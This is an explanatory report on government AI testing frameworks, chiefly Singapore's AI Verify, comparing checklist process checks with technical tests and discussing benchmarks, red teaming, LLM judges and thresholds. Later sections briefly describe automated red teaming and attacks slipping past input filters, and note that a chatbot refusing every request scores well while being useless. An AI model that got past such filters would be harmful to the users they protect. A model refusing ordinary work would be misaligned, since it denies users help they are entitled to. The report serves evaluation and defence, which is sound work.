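# Government testing frameworks for AI systems: process checks and technical tests

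## What government testing frameworks for AI are

A government testing framework for AI is a published list of criteria for judging whether an AI system is fair, explainable, robust and well governed, and of the kinds of evidence that count towards each criterion. A public agency writes the list, and the organisations that build or use AI systems usually apply it to themselves. Singapore released the first version of its framework, AI Verify, in 2022, and the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia have since published frameworks or laws that cover many of the same topics.

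The evidence in these frameworks comes from process checks and technical tests. A process check is a checklist item that an organisation answers with documents to show that it carried out a stated step. A technical test runs an AI system, or part of one, on chosen inputs and computes a result from the outputs. AI Verify labels the two kinds separately, which makes the difference easy to see.

### A loan model examined in two ways

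The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a sample published to show what the Foundation's software produces. Its example uses an invented firm, ABC Company, and a mock model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default. The Foundation is a subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency behind AI Verify.

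Some of the questions in the sample are about the company, such as whether it assessed the risks of this particular use, whether it preferred a model whose decisions it could explain, and whether it has decided which characteristics of applicants, like gender, count as sensitive. A reviewer can answer all of these from files, without running the model. ABC Company answered Yes to 32 of 85 such items, No to 29 and Not Applicable to 24. A Yes means that documentary evidence exists.

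The remaining questions are about what the model does when it runs, which the software checked with three tests. The first ranked the model's inputs by their influence on its predictions. Loan amount and income ranked highest, followed directly by age, gender and race. The second altered the test data, and the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26%. The third compared error rates between two gender groups and found gaps of 0.04 or less.

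The answers to the process checks can't be inferred from the results of the technical tests, or vice versa. ABC Company answered No to its only process check on explainability, which concerned a preference for models that are easy to interpret. Yet its model was a logistic regression, one of the simpler kinds to interpret, and the explainability test ran on it without trouble. ABC Company's answers are placeholders, but a real lender could easily end up with the same combination. It could also have a complete set of documents and a model whose accuracy halves when the data change a little.

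### Testing, evaluation, assurance and certification

"Testing" and "evaluation" have no settled meanings in this field. In the United Kingdom's framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, "testing" means checking the whole AI-enabled system, including its interfaces and data flows, while "evaluation" means assessing how well the model within it performs against agreed qualities. Testing produces evidence, evaluation interprets it, and assurance is the resulting confidence. The International AI Safety Report 2025, quoted in Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, uses "evaluation" much more broadly, for any systematic assessment of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or impacts, including audits. Singapore's documents use "technical testing" for tests of both models and whole products.

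Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system meets stated criteria. Certification also requires a separate body to formally vouch for a claim. When AI Verify launched, the OECD.AI article *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency* listed certification bodies among the things a mature market would still need. These bodies would approve outside testers' reports and certify performance claims about models. Accreditation recognises a testing firm's competence but does not vouch for the systems the firm tests.

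A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, such as an applicant's details into a prediction of default. An application is the product that people use, which contains the model. The lender's application would also include the online form and the rule that turns a prediction into a refusal, while a chatbot would include the instructions and filters around a large language model (LLM). IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) focuses on applications because they affect the public most directly, whereas most discussion of generative AI testing had been about models.

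The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use, whether or not it also built the system. A bank that buys a credit model from a vendor is a deployer, and it may know little about how the vendor trained the model. Singapore's framework has items for organisations that use a third party's model. Under one of them, the organisation assembles its own test set and uses it to check the vendor's accuracy claim.

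A criterion is a stated outcome, for example that a model's error rates should not differ unfairly between groups. A threshold is the score at which a system counts as acceptable for its use. A framework can provide criteria without thresholds, as AI Verify largely does. IMDA's reason is that acceptable error depends on the setting, since a medical diagnosis application needs more accuracy than one that handles general customer enquiries. Each organisation therefore sets its own thresholds.

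### Framework, toolkit and report

The law firm Bird & Bird distinguishes three things that people call "AI Verify": a testing framework, a software toolkit and a testing report.

The framework is a document that lists principles, the outcomes an organisation should reach under each, the steps for reaching them and the evidence for each step. Anyone can read it, and a company can work through it in a spreadsheet without installing any test software.

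The toolkit is a program that a company downloads and runs on its own machines, without sharing its model or data. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit*, the software tests fairness, explainability and robustness in traditional AI, meaning models that classify or predict, and records the company's answers to the process checks. The foundation's *How It Works* explains that the user first chooses or designs a report, which determines the tests and checks needed, and the program then collects the model file, datasets and test settings. The program tests the model as a black box, feeding in inputs and reading outputs without examining the internal workings.

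The report records the results for one model on one date. The sample report for ABC Company is 71 pages long and names the exact model file and test dataset. Its summary page lists three out of three tests as "successfully run", including the one in which accuracy dropped to 26%, because the phrase means only that the tests finished.

This is why it makes little sense to say a system has "passed" AI Verify. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, a leaflet from the time of the 2023 release, states that there is "no pass or fail". A company that announces it has used AI Verify may have completed the checklist, run the software, or done both, and a customer would have to read the report to find out which it did and what the results were.

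### AI Verify from 2022 to 2026

Singapore's Minister for Communications and Information, Josephine Teo, announced AI Verify at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 25 May 2022. IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission had developed it as a pilot. Ten companies, including Google, Meta and DBS Bank, had tested it or commented on it. According to the Ministry of Communications and Information's launch statement, *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), AI Verify would check companies' claims about their own systems, but it would not define ethical standards or guarantee that an assessed system was safe or free from bias.

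That first version had eight principles, with process checks for all of them and technical tests for three: explainability, robustness and fairness. IMDA hoped that as more companies used the tests, they would agree on acceptable scores for each industry. The 2026 Starter Kit still leaves each organisation to decide which scores are acceptable.

On 7 June 2023 Singapore released the framework and toolkit as open source. By then the list of principles had grown to 11, with the addition of security, data governance, and inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being. The AI Verify Foundation launched the same month to develop the tools further. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) lists IMDA, Aicadium, IBM, Microsoft, Google, Red Hat and Salesforce as the seven leading members that guide the foundation's direction. Several of these companies sell the kind of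 AI systems the tools examine.

The 2023 toolkit could not test generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The AI Verify Foundation later released separate software for this, called Project Moonshot. It runs benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) on language models and applications, and supports red teaming, the active probing of a system for failures. The framework itself began to cover generative AI, alongside traditional AI, with an edition that the Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* page dates to 29 May 2025.

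That edition, the *AI Verify Testing Framework* (2025) by IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, keeps the 11 principles. It contains 112 numbered processes, five of them labelled "technical testing". Those five fall under four principles, the original three plus safety.

| Principle | What it concerns | Items labelled technical testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | Telling affected people how the system is used and where its limits lie | None |
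| Explainability | The factors behind a system's decisions and behaviour | Traditional AI |
| Reproducibility | Consistent results that another party can obtain again | None |
| Safety | Preventing harm to people | Generative AI |
| Security | Protecting systems and data from unauthorised access or disruption | None |
| Robustness | Working properly despite unexpected input or attack | Traditional and generative AI |
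| Fairness | Avoiding unintended and inappropriate discrimination | Traditional and generative AI, as separate items |
| Data governance | The quality, origin and lawful use of data | None |
| Accountability | Clear responsibility within the organisation | None |
| Human agency and oversight | People's ability to intervene and override the system | None |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | Benefits for people and the planet | None |

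Some items that involve running the model are not labelled as technical testing. Under one reproducibility item, for instance, the organisation gives the model the same input several times and checks whether the outputs stay within accepted limits. The evidence for this item is an internal document recording the exercise.

### A checklist, with the measuring done elsewhere

In January 2026 IMDA published its Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models. IMDA describes the AI Verify Testing Framework as "a process checklist" when explaining how the kit relates to earlier publications. In 2022 the government had presented AI Verify as a combination of technical tests and process checks, so the newer description might seem to give it a lesser role.

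Every item in the framework's 2025 edition, including the five technical ones, ends with a box headed "process checks completed", in which the organisation marks Yes, No or N/A. For the generative AI safety item, the organisation picks suitable benchmarks, runs them, carries out red teaming and has the relevant people decide whether the scores are acceptable for the intended use. The evidence is a set of documented results from a tool such as Project Moonshot. The framework therefore calls for a measurement, the software produces it, and the Starter Kit gives guidance on designing the test and choosing a threshold. A ticked box next to a technical item confirms that somebody ran a test, but readers have to look at the documented results to learn how the system performed.

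On 14 October 2026, IMDA announced a second starter kit for testing, this one for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit covers both an agent's result and how the agent reached it, including the tools it used, the information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions. IMDA named the first five accredited testing firms on the same day.

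### The other governments' frameworks

The closest American counterpart to AI Verify is the AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published it in January 2023 for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. The framework groups recommended actions under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and a later profile applies them to generative AI. IMDA has worked with NIST on crosswalks, which are tables that match the items of one framework to those of another. The AI Verify Foundation dates the first crosswalk to 2023.

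The European Union's AI Act is a law that came into force in August 2024, with its obligations taking effect in stages. It binds companies that supply AI systems in the EU and organisations that deploy them there, including some based elsewhere. Its most demanding obligations for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, which include most systems for assessing individuals' creditworthiness. A lender with a model like ABC Company's would therefore face legal requirements in the EU, whereas AI Verify imposes none.

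The British framework is for a smaller audience of government departments, agencies and other public bodies that build or buy AI. The Cross-Government Testing Community, a network of public sector staff, wrote it, and CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) records the publication of a beta version in June 2025. Departments may adapt the framework to their needs. It describes itself as "not a checklist or a rigid standard", but it is also meant to set a minimum baseline for systems that affect the public. It does not replace existing legal duties.

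Australia's AI technical standard is also for the public sector. The Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees the federal government's use of technology, published it in 2025 to guide agencies in designing, buying, operating and retiring AI systems. It does not regulate private companies, but agencies may expect the AI products they buy from those companies to meet the standard.

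## What a process check asks for and what it shows

Every item in AI Verify's checklist belongs to a principle, such as accountability or robustness. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* page, each item lists an outcome, a process for achieving it and the evidence that the organisation followed the process. The organisation answers Yes, No or N/A and can add an explanation, which the checklist calls an elaboration.

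### Two items in detail

The table below breaks down two items from the 2025 edition, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*. One is about a governance committee and the other about documenting a system's limitations. A model card is a short document describing a model's purpose, performance and limits.

| Part | Item 9.5.2 | Item 6.3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
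| Principle | Accountability | Robustness |
| Outcome | Clear internal governance, with clear roles and responsibilities for the use of AI | A review of what could lower the system's accuracy, and an assessment of whether serious harm could follow |
| Process | Set up teams or a committee drawn from data science, technology, risk and product; if that is impractical, add AI to existing risk or compliance structures | Document the intended uses, risks and limitations, for example in a model card |
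| Evidence | Internal documents, such as a procedure manual, showing that a sufficiently representative AI governance committee exists | A model card that records the intended uses, risks and limitations |

In item 9.5.2, the process is broader than the evidence. A small lender that makes its existing risk manager responsible for AI has followed the process but has no committee to document. It could mark Yes and explain the arrangement in the elaboration, or mark N/A because the process is addressed to organisations that use AI across departments. Two lenders with the same arrangement could therefore give different answers.

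The evidence for 9.5.2 also concerns only the committee's existence and membership. A company can mark Yes without showing how often the committee meets, whether it has ever discussed the lending model, or whether it can stop a launch. Item 10.3.1, on human oversight, comes closer to covering the power to stop a launch. One of its several suggested examples of evidence is sending high-risk systems to management or the governance committee for approval before launch, but a company can mark Yes without requiring that approval.

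In item 6.3.1, the outcome is a review and an assessment, but the process only requires writing something down. Suppose a lender writes in its model card that predictions may be less accurate for applicants with short credit histories. This documents a limitation, so the lender can mark Yes without having measured how much less accurate the predictions are or considered what happens to people it wrongly refuses.

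Item 6.4.1 has a different outcome, which is to consider whether the system's own operation could invalidate the data or assumptions behind it. For instance, a lender that refuses a whole group of applicants never finds out which of them would have repaid. But the process and evidence for 6.4.1 match those for 6.3.1 word for word, so a single model card can support a Yes on both items.

### What the three answers mean

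In ABC Company's sample report, a Yes requires documentary evidence, and a No means the company hasn't implemented the step and may face a risk that it should assess or reduce. The AI Verify Foundation advises companies to review their reasons for each No from time to time, and to reconsider each N/A if the model or its operating environment changes. A company can therefore complete the checklist with many No answers.

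Elaborations are optional in practice. Under both explainability and data governance, the sample report notes that the company gave no reason for its answers but still marks the checklist as complete.

Organisations also cannot record partial completion. Item 9.5.4, on incident management, combines at least six tasks, including setting criteria for reporting incidents, verifying the skills of the response team and measuring how quickly the organisation acts on recommendations. An organisation that does four of them has to choose between Yes and No.

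### How many items there are

The number of checks depends on the version. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, a guide to the toolkit, gives 85 testable criteria, the same number as ABC Company's report. The 2025 edition has 112 items. The counters on the Foundation's current *AI Verify Testing Framework* page add up to 106.

| Principle | 2023 sample report | 2025 edition | Current web page |
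| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | 8 | 13 | 15 |
| Explainability | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Reproducibility | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Safety | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Security | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Robustness | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Fairness | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Data governance | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 16 | 14 |
| Human agency and oversight | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 1 | 2 | 6 |
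| **Total** | **85** | **112** | **106** |

The web page probably counts only the checks for generative AI. The Foundation's software for completing the checklist covers only generative AI, and for seven of the 11 principles, the page's count equals the number of items in the 2025 edition that apply to generative AI. The counts for the other four differ, so the page may be based on a slightly different text.

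These totals work poorly as a score. Security has 14 items and explainability has two, so a company could answer No to both explainability items and still report Yes on 110 of the 112 items.

The content of an item can also change between versions. In 2023, the reproducibility item on repeated inputs set the accepted limits at 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean if the data followed a normal distribution, a range that covers about 95% of cases. In the 2025 edition, the system's owner decides what limits to accept. A Yes from 2023 and a Yes from 2025 could therefore reflect different standards of consistency.

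### Three labels for evidence

Each item in the 2025 edition has a label for the kind of evidence it needs. For 85 of the 112 items (the match with the 85 checks of 2023 is coincidental), the evidence is ordinary paperwork: policies, manuals, logs, or correspondence with users and suppliers. The usual label is "internal documentation".

Another 22 items are labelled "internal documentation of physical testing". Six are under reproducibility, five each under robustness and fairness, four under safety, and one each under accountability and human oversight. The AI Verify Foundation doesn't define the phrase, and none of the work is physical in the usual sense. Some items involve a test, such as running a vendor's model on the organisation's own test set. Others involve keeping a backup server ready or blocking users who behave suspiciously. The label seems to mean that someone worked directly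 on the system and kept a record of it, whether or not they measured anything.

The remaining five items are the technical tests. Their evidence comes under the heading "metrics" and consists of values from a testing tool.

The labels are only a rough guide to whether anyone ran the model. Item 7.3.1 is a counterfactual fairness assessment, which examines whether a prediction changes when only a sensitive attribute such as gender changes. That normally requires running the model, but the item is labelled simply "internal documentation". Item 8.3.2, on detecting personal information in generated output, has the same label, even though the Foundation suggests using Project Moonshot for it. A reviewer has to read the process itself to find out what the organisation should have done.

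The five technical items are the hardest to interpret, because each combines a measurement with a Yes or No. Under item 6.1.1, an organisation with a traditional AI model calculates the model's accuracy, adds noise to the data, calculates the accuracy again and compares the two figures. ABC Company could mark Yes even if its model's accuracy dropped sharply, because nobody has to decide how large a drop is acceptable.

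The generative AI items on safety and fairness include a decision about whether the scores are acceptable, but a Yes would be accurate even if the people responsible had decided they were not. The 2023 report kept the technical tests separate from the 85 process checks. The 2025 edition puts both in one list, so a count of Yes answers now combines items about committees and model cards with items about test runs.

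### From a document to a system's behaviour

Suppose a lender marks Yes on item 9.5.2 and tells customers that its lending model is under effective oversight. The customers would be right to believe this if three premises hold:

1. **The document is genuine.** The committee described in the manual exists, and its remit covers the lending model.
2. **Practice follows the document.** The committee meets, examines the lending model and acts on what it finds.
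3. **The practice produces the property claimed.** The committee's work prevents or corrects bad decisions by the model.

A reviewer who reads the manual learns something about whether the document is genuine, but much less about whether anyone follows it or whether following it helps. Moderate doubts about each of these add up. Suppose a customer puts the chance that the document is genuine at 90%, the chance that staff follow a genuine document at 80%, and the chance that following it produces effective oversight at 70%. The chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. The chance of effective oversight is at least that high, because a company can also oversee its models well without having written anything down.

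A genuine document can still be unreliable. It may describe an earlier version of the model, or address a different question from the one on the checklist. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) found examples of the second problem in checklists that researchers had completed for EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. Asked whether their paper discussed the potential risks of the work, some researchers answered Yes and pointed to a "Limitations" section that covered only technical details and left out the effects on other people. A company could do the same with the model card for item 6.3.1.

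Even if a document is genuine, staff may not follow it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It found that in finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply, organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided systematic support or staff with the right expertise, so the testing remained improvised. More than 120 of the 161 studies mentioned that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development.

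In studies published since 2023, Deng and colleagues found more dedicated roles and more established procedures for fairness testing. Some employers had begun to count good documentation when they measured practitioners' performance. These changes make it more likely that practice matches the document, at least in the companies researchers have studied.

Staff may follow a procedure faithfully and keep complete, honest records of it, yet the procedure may not work. In a 2022 study in the review, practitioners tried to reduce bias by deleting sex from the data, which is often ineffective because other information about a person can reveal much the same thing. In a 2023 study, also in the review, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then picked some to argue that the model was fair.

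### What only documents can show

The best argument for process checks is that many properties people care about don't appear in a model's outputs. Item 1.6.1, for example, covers whether an organisation has a way for users and outsiders to report harm, with protection for whistleblowers. A tester could not learn from running a loan model whether a refused applicant has anywhere to complain.

Under item 8.2.1, the organisation keeps a record of where its data came from, how the data changed over time, who labelled it and whether anyone checked the labels for bias. If one company bought a dataset lawfully and another stole a copy, models trained on it in the same way would behave identically, so only a record of the data's origin could show which company obtained it lawfully.

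Process checks also cover decisions that affect what a test result means. A fairness test produces a value for a chosen metric, but it can't show why the organisation chose that metric over others that might have given worse results. Item 7.5.1 is about documenting that choice. Deng and colleagues describe a field study in which poor documentation of how a team had selected its metrics led to ambiguous evaluation results and made the model's outputs difficult to explain.

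A Yes is much stronger evidence for some items than for others, although the checklist gives them all the same box. A signed contract that makes a supplier liable for failures, as in item 4.5.2, creates that liability by itself. A customer can confirm that a privacy policy is public, as in item 1.4.1, by visiting the company's website. The manual for the governance committee in item 9.5.2 is weaker evidence of effective oversight, which depends heavily on how people behave.

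A No is often more informative than a Yes. A company that has a complaints procedure has little reason to deny it, so a No is probably true. Customers have more reason to ask for evidence of a Yes, because that answer is in the company's interest.

Documents can also commit an organisation to future work. Under item 10.5.1, the organisation sets a schedule for retesting, such as every two years or whenever it substantially modifies the system. A customer would want to know the schedule, since a technical test yields a result for one version of a model on one set of data, and a model that performed well at launch may not do so a year later.

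### The charge of box-ticking

Critics of process checks often say that organisations will produce documents to satisfy the checklist without changing how they work. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in several studies worried that documentation could become a compliance exercise and stop supporting reflection or accountability.

The EMNLP checklists have a format close to AI Verify's, with 23 questions answered Yes, No or N/A and space to justify most of the answers. Jinnath and Zhao collected 73,922 answers from 3,214 accepted papers. In the conference's main track, they classed 53% of authors as dismissing the potential risks or social impacts of their work. Of the 2,074 justifications they examined for No answers, 44.9% were blank or no more than ten words long.

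These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Jinnath and Zhao judged the justifications by word count alone, and they acknowledge that a ten-word explanation can be adequate. Some of the papers may also have carried little risk. The researchers who responded were submitting conference papers and had different incentives from a company that wants to reassure its customers or prepare for an audit.

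Justifications were best for questions about computational experiments, which researchers have to document anyway for their work. The question about risks had the highest share of blank justifications, at 17.1%. If companies behave similarly, they will tend to give better evidence for AI Verify's items on version control and logging than for its items on risks and limitations.

People filling in a checklist may also have an incentive to answer Yes. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier analysis of 10,405 conference submissions, in which papers with more Yes answers were more likely to be accepted. Better papers may simply have done more of the things on the list, but some authors gave the same answer to every question, which suggests that they weren't reading the questions. AI Verify has no pass mark, but a company that plans to show its report to customers has a similar reason to prefer Yes.

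Defenders of checklists can point out that Jinnath and Zhao could find the gaps only because the EMNLP answers were public. A bad answer that outsiders can read is more useful than no answer. Item 1.1.6 of AI Verify only suggests sharing the AI Verify report with relevant stakeholders, and a company can keep its answers private.

Jinnath and Zhao recommend that the form reject blank justifications and that reviewers examine the answers on risk more closely. AI Verify could adopt a similar rule for elaborations, though companies may just write longer excuses. Reviewers would learn more from documents produced during real work, such as the minutes of a meeting at which the committee delayed a launch, than from a manual written for the checklist. How much anyone can trust the reviewers depends partly on their independence from the company.

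There is also some evidence that people find checklists and guidelines useful. In one study in the review by Deng and colleagues, practitioners said a Google guidebook on designing AI products had shown them risks to customers that they had overlooked. In another, data scientists and product managers adapted a fairness checklist to their own work and built it into their existing tools.

However, this research can't establish whether checklists make AI systems better. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, while only two ran controlled experiments. Most of the evidence is therefore practitioners' accounts of their own work. Only nine studies included participants from Asia, which is another reason to be cautious about applying the findings to Singapore.

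### Evidence from certification and surgery

Other fields have measured outcomes more directly. Many companies obtain certificates for their management systems, which are the policies, roles and reviews they use to run part of their work. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, but standards in other fields have a longer record.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that had adopted the quality standard ISO 9001 with similar companies that had not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, estimated that certification to OHSAS 18001, a standard written specifically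 for workplace safety, reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%.

These results suggest that management systems can change outcomes, and that the effect may be larger for the outcomes a standard targets. But companies choose whether to seek certification, and even careful matching may miss differences between those that do and those that don't. Certification also involves an outside auditor, whereas a company can complete AI Verify's checklist on its own.

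The best-known comparison is from surgery. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities around the world. Surgical teams used it to confirm steps such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of serious complications from 11% to 7%. The study compared each hospital before and after the change, without a separate control group, so other improvements may have contributed.

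Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

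Researchers disagree about why the results differed. Ontario's hospitals had lower death rates to begin with, which left less room for improvement, and three months may have been too short for teams to change their habits. The hospitals in the 2009 study may also have put more effort into training and local adaptation, while some in Ontario may have adopted the list mainly because they had to. Completed checklists would show little of this difference.

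## What a technical test measures and how far its result reaches

A lender can complete every process check in AI Verify without learning how often its model is wrong. To find out, a tester has to run the model on cases with known answers and count the errors. The result describes the model's performance on those cases, and whether it also holds for next month's applicants depends on which cases the tester chose, how many there were and how the tester scored the answers.

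### The parts of a test

A technical test needs something to test, a dataset of inputs, a metric, an evaluator and a threshold. IMDA compares the dataset to an exam paper, which often comes with an answer key, the metric to the grading scale, and the evaluator to the teacher who marks the answers.

| Part | Loan model | Customer service chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thing tested | A saved model file | The whole application, including its instructions and filters |
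| Dataset | Past applicants with a recorded repayment history | Questions that customers might ask, with reference answers |
| Metric | Share of correct predictions | Share of answers that match the reference |
| Evaluator | Code that compares each prediction with the record | A person or a second language model that compares each answer with the reference |
| Threshold | The lowest accuracy the lender accepts | The lowest share of matching answers the company accepts |

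Choosing metrics for free text takes more thought than choosing them for predictions. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot about returning headphones, and a full answer consists of five claims about things like deadlines and shipping costs. If the chatbot gives four of them correctly and adds nothing else, its precision is 100%, because every claim it made is correct, but its completeness is 80%, because it left out one of the five. IMDA suggests that a question-answering application might favour precision, since users can ask a follow-up question. An application that finds the relevant clauses in a contract needs completeness as well.

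### Loading a model and querying an application

The AI Verify Toolkit runs test data through a copy of the trained model, saved as a file or folder. According to the AI Verify Foundation, it accepts models that take tabular data or images. Its results include eight parity metrics for fairness and the model's accuracy before and after the software alters the inputs. Because the tester has the file, they know which model produced the results and can run it again.

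Project Moonshot tests an application by sending it prompts over a network connection and recording the replies, so it doesn't need the model file. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains the steps. The tester selects the application's endpoint (the address where it accepts requests), enters an access key, and picks a "cookbook", a ready-made set of tests for one risk, such as data disclosure. The data disclosure cookbook also needs a language model to judge the replies, and the guide uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, an old model by 2026 standards. Finally, the tester chooses how many prompts to run.

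Moonshot produces a grade from A to E and a file with every prompt, reply and judgement. The Foundation tells users to decide for themselves what is acceptable. An A from 20 prompts is much weaker evidence than an A from 500. The tester can't see what is behind the endpoint, so a vendor could update the model between two runs without the tester knowing.

### Benchmarks and red teaming

A benchmark uses the same prompts every time, so it is good for comparing two applications or two versions of one. It covers the failures that its designers anticipated. Most benchmarks also consist of single questions, whereas some chatbots fail only late in a long conversation.

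Red teamers adapt their approach to what the application does. They may play a malicious user, or an ordinary one who asks confusing questions. In automated red teaming, an attacking language model writes a prompt, scores the reply and uses the score to write a better prompt. It repeats this until an attack succeeds or it runs out of attempts.

A percentage from red teaming means something different from a benchmark score. If testers get a chatbot to misbehave in 30 of 100 conversations, customers won't necessarily see failures 30% of the time, because the testers were trying to cause them and learned from each attempt. IMDA also lists the number of turns before the first unsafe reply as a metric, which gives some idea of how much effort an attacker needs.

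Red teaming can also find problems that arise without any attack. In late 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence ran an exercise in which experts from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in language models, working in their own languages. They found that bias was fairly common in everyday use. Gender bias was the most frequent kind, largely in situations involving women and caregiving. The exercise also produced data for new benchmarks, which developers can use to check that a problem stays fixed.

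### Output testing and component testing

Output testing treats an application as a black box and checks what users would receive. Component testing examines the parts inside, such as the filter that screens incoming questions, the standing instructions to the model, or the search system that fetches documents for it. A tester can run a component by itself, or switch it off and see how the application's results change.

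Component tests can reveal faults that output tests miss. A chatbot might give the right refund period even though its search system fetched an irrelevant document. An output test would count this as a success, but the chatbot might well give the wrong answer once the refund policy changed.

Technical tests can also show how to fix a failure. Suppose an attack gets past an input filter that only blocks prompts it rates as more than 70% likely to be an attack. If the filter rated this one at 60%, the developer could lower the cut-off, though the filter would then block more harmless questions. If it rated the prompt at 2%, a small change to the cut-off wouldn't help.

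### Fixed rules and language models as judges

A rule-based evaluator uses fixed code to check an answer, for instance whether it is exactly "B". It takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It works badly on free text, because sentences such as "the cat sleeps on the sofa" and "a feline snoozes on the couch" mean the same thing but share few words.

Testers often give another language model the marking criteria and have it score the replies, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. The judge can recognise a paraphrase, but it may score the same reply differently on different runs or give answers higher scores for being longer. Smaller models trained for one kind of judgement tend to be more consistent but are less useful outside that task.

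*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why the criteria matter with the example of a company that might want its refund chatbot to decline all conversations about self-harm because of the liability. A general safety classifier would probably approve a kind and harmless reply on the subject, which the company would count as a failure. Goh and colleagues, who work mainly at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, found that LLM judges were the most effective way to detect refusals in two public-facing chatbots. They advise organisations to check any evaluator against human annotations.

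### Setting the threshold

AI Verify sets no thresholds, so each organisation chooses its own. IMDA advises doing so before testing, because people who have already seen a score may be tempted to set the threshold just below it. An organisation can change the threshold afterwards if it documents its reasons. It might tighten the threshold if the failures are worse than it expected, or relax it if another safeguard would catch them.

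For severe or irreversible harms, IMDA recommends hard gates, which are thresholds a system must meet regardless of its average score. For example, no benchmark failures are acceptable for content about terrorism or child sexual exploitation. Laws can also impose a hard gate, such as a minimum accuracy for a fraud detection system.

An organisation can use a comparative threshold where no absolute figure is obvious. It might require an application to do at least as well as the people who did the job before, a competing product, the previous version or the underlying model. Results for different products can only be compared if the testers used similar methods. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) presents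 the standard as a way to make results more reproducible and comparable.

Litmus, a testing service that GovTech built for Singapore's government agencies, has a default threshold of 95% safe responses. It offers 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing replies, in categories such as political content and specialised advice. An application tested on all of them can give up to 80 unsafe responses and still meet the default. Agencies can adjust the threshold, but they have to investigate any failure that is serious enough, such as harmful specialised advice, whatever the overall score. GovTech labels the service a proof of concept on its *Litmus* page, last updated in May 2025.

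IMDA gives two reasons for the 95% threshold: most users are benign, and no application can resist every creative attack. These are good reasons to set the threshold below 100%, but they don't explain why it should be 95% rather than 93% or 98%.

The score is the share of safe responses to prompts that are mostly attempts to cause trouble, so a score of 95% doesn't mean that one ordinary user in 20 will get an unsafe reply. A chatbot that refused every request could score 100% and be useless, so Goh and colleagues recommend measuring usefulness separately. They add that an application with a poor score may still be fit to launch if other safeguards, such as requiring users to log in, make attacks less likely.

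### How much a sample can show

Suppose a chatbot responds safely to all 100 prompts in a test. If its true failure rate were 3%, the chance of this result would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. If the rate were 2%, the chance would be 13%. The test is therefore good evidence against failure rates above 3%, but not against a rate of 2%. After zero failures, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts.

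When a test does find failures, the usual 95% margin of error around a score *p* from *n* prompts is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 95% on 50 prompts, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05/50), or about 6 percentage points. For the same score on Litmus's 1,600 prompts, it is about 1 point.

| Number of prompts | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate after zero failures | Margin around a score of 95% |
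| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0 points |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.3 points |
| 200 | 1.5% | 3.0 points |
| 1,600 | 0.19% | 1.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.4 points |

The margin formula is crude for small samples and can give ranges above 100%. A better method, the Wilson interval, gives a range of about 87% to 99% for a chatbot with 48 safe responses out of 50.

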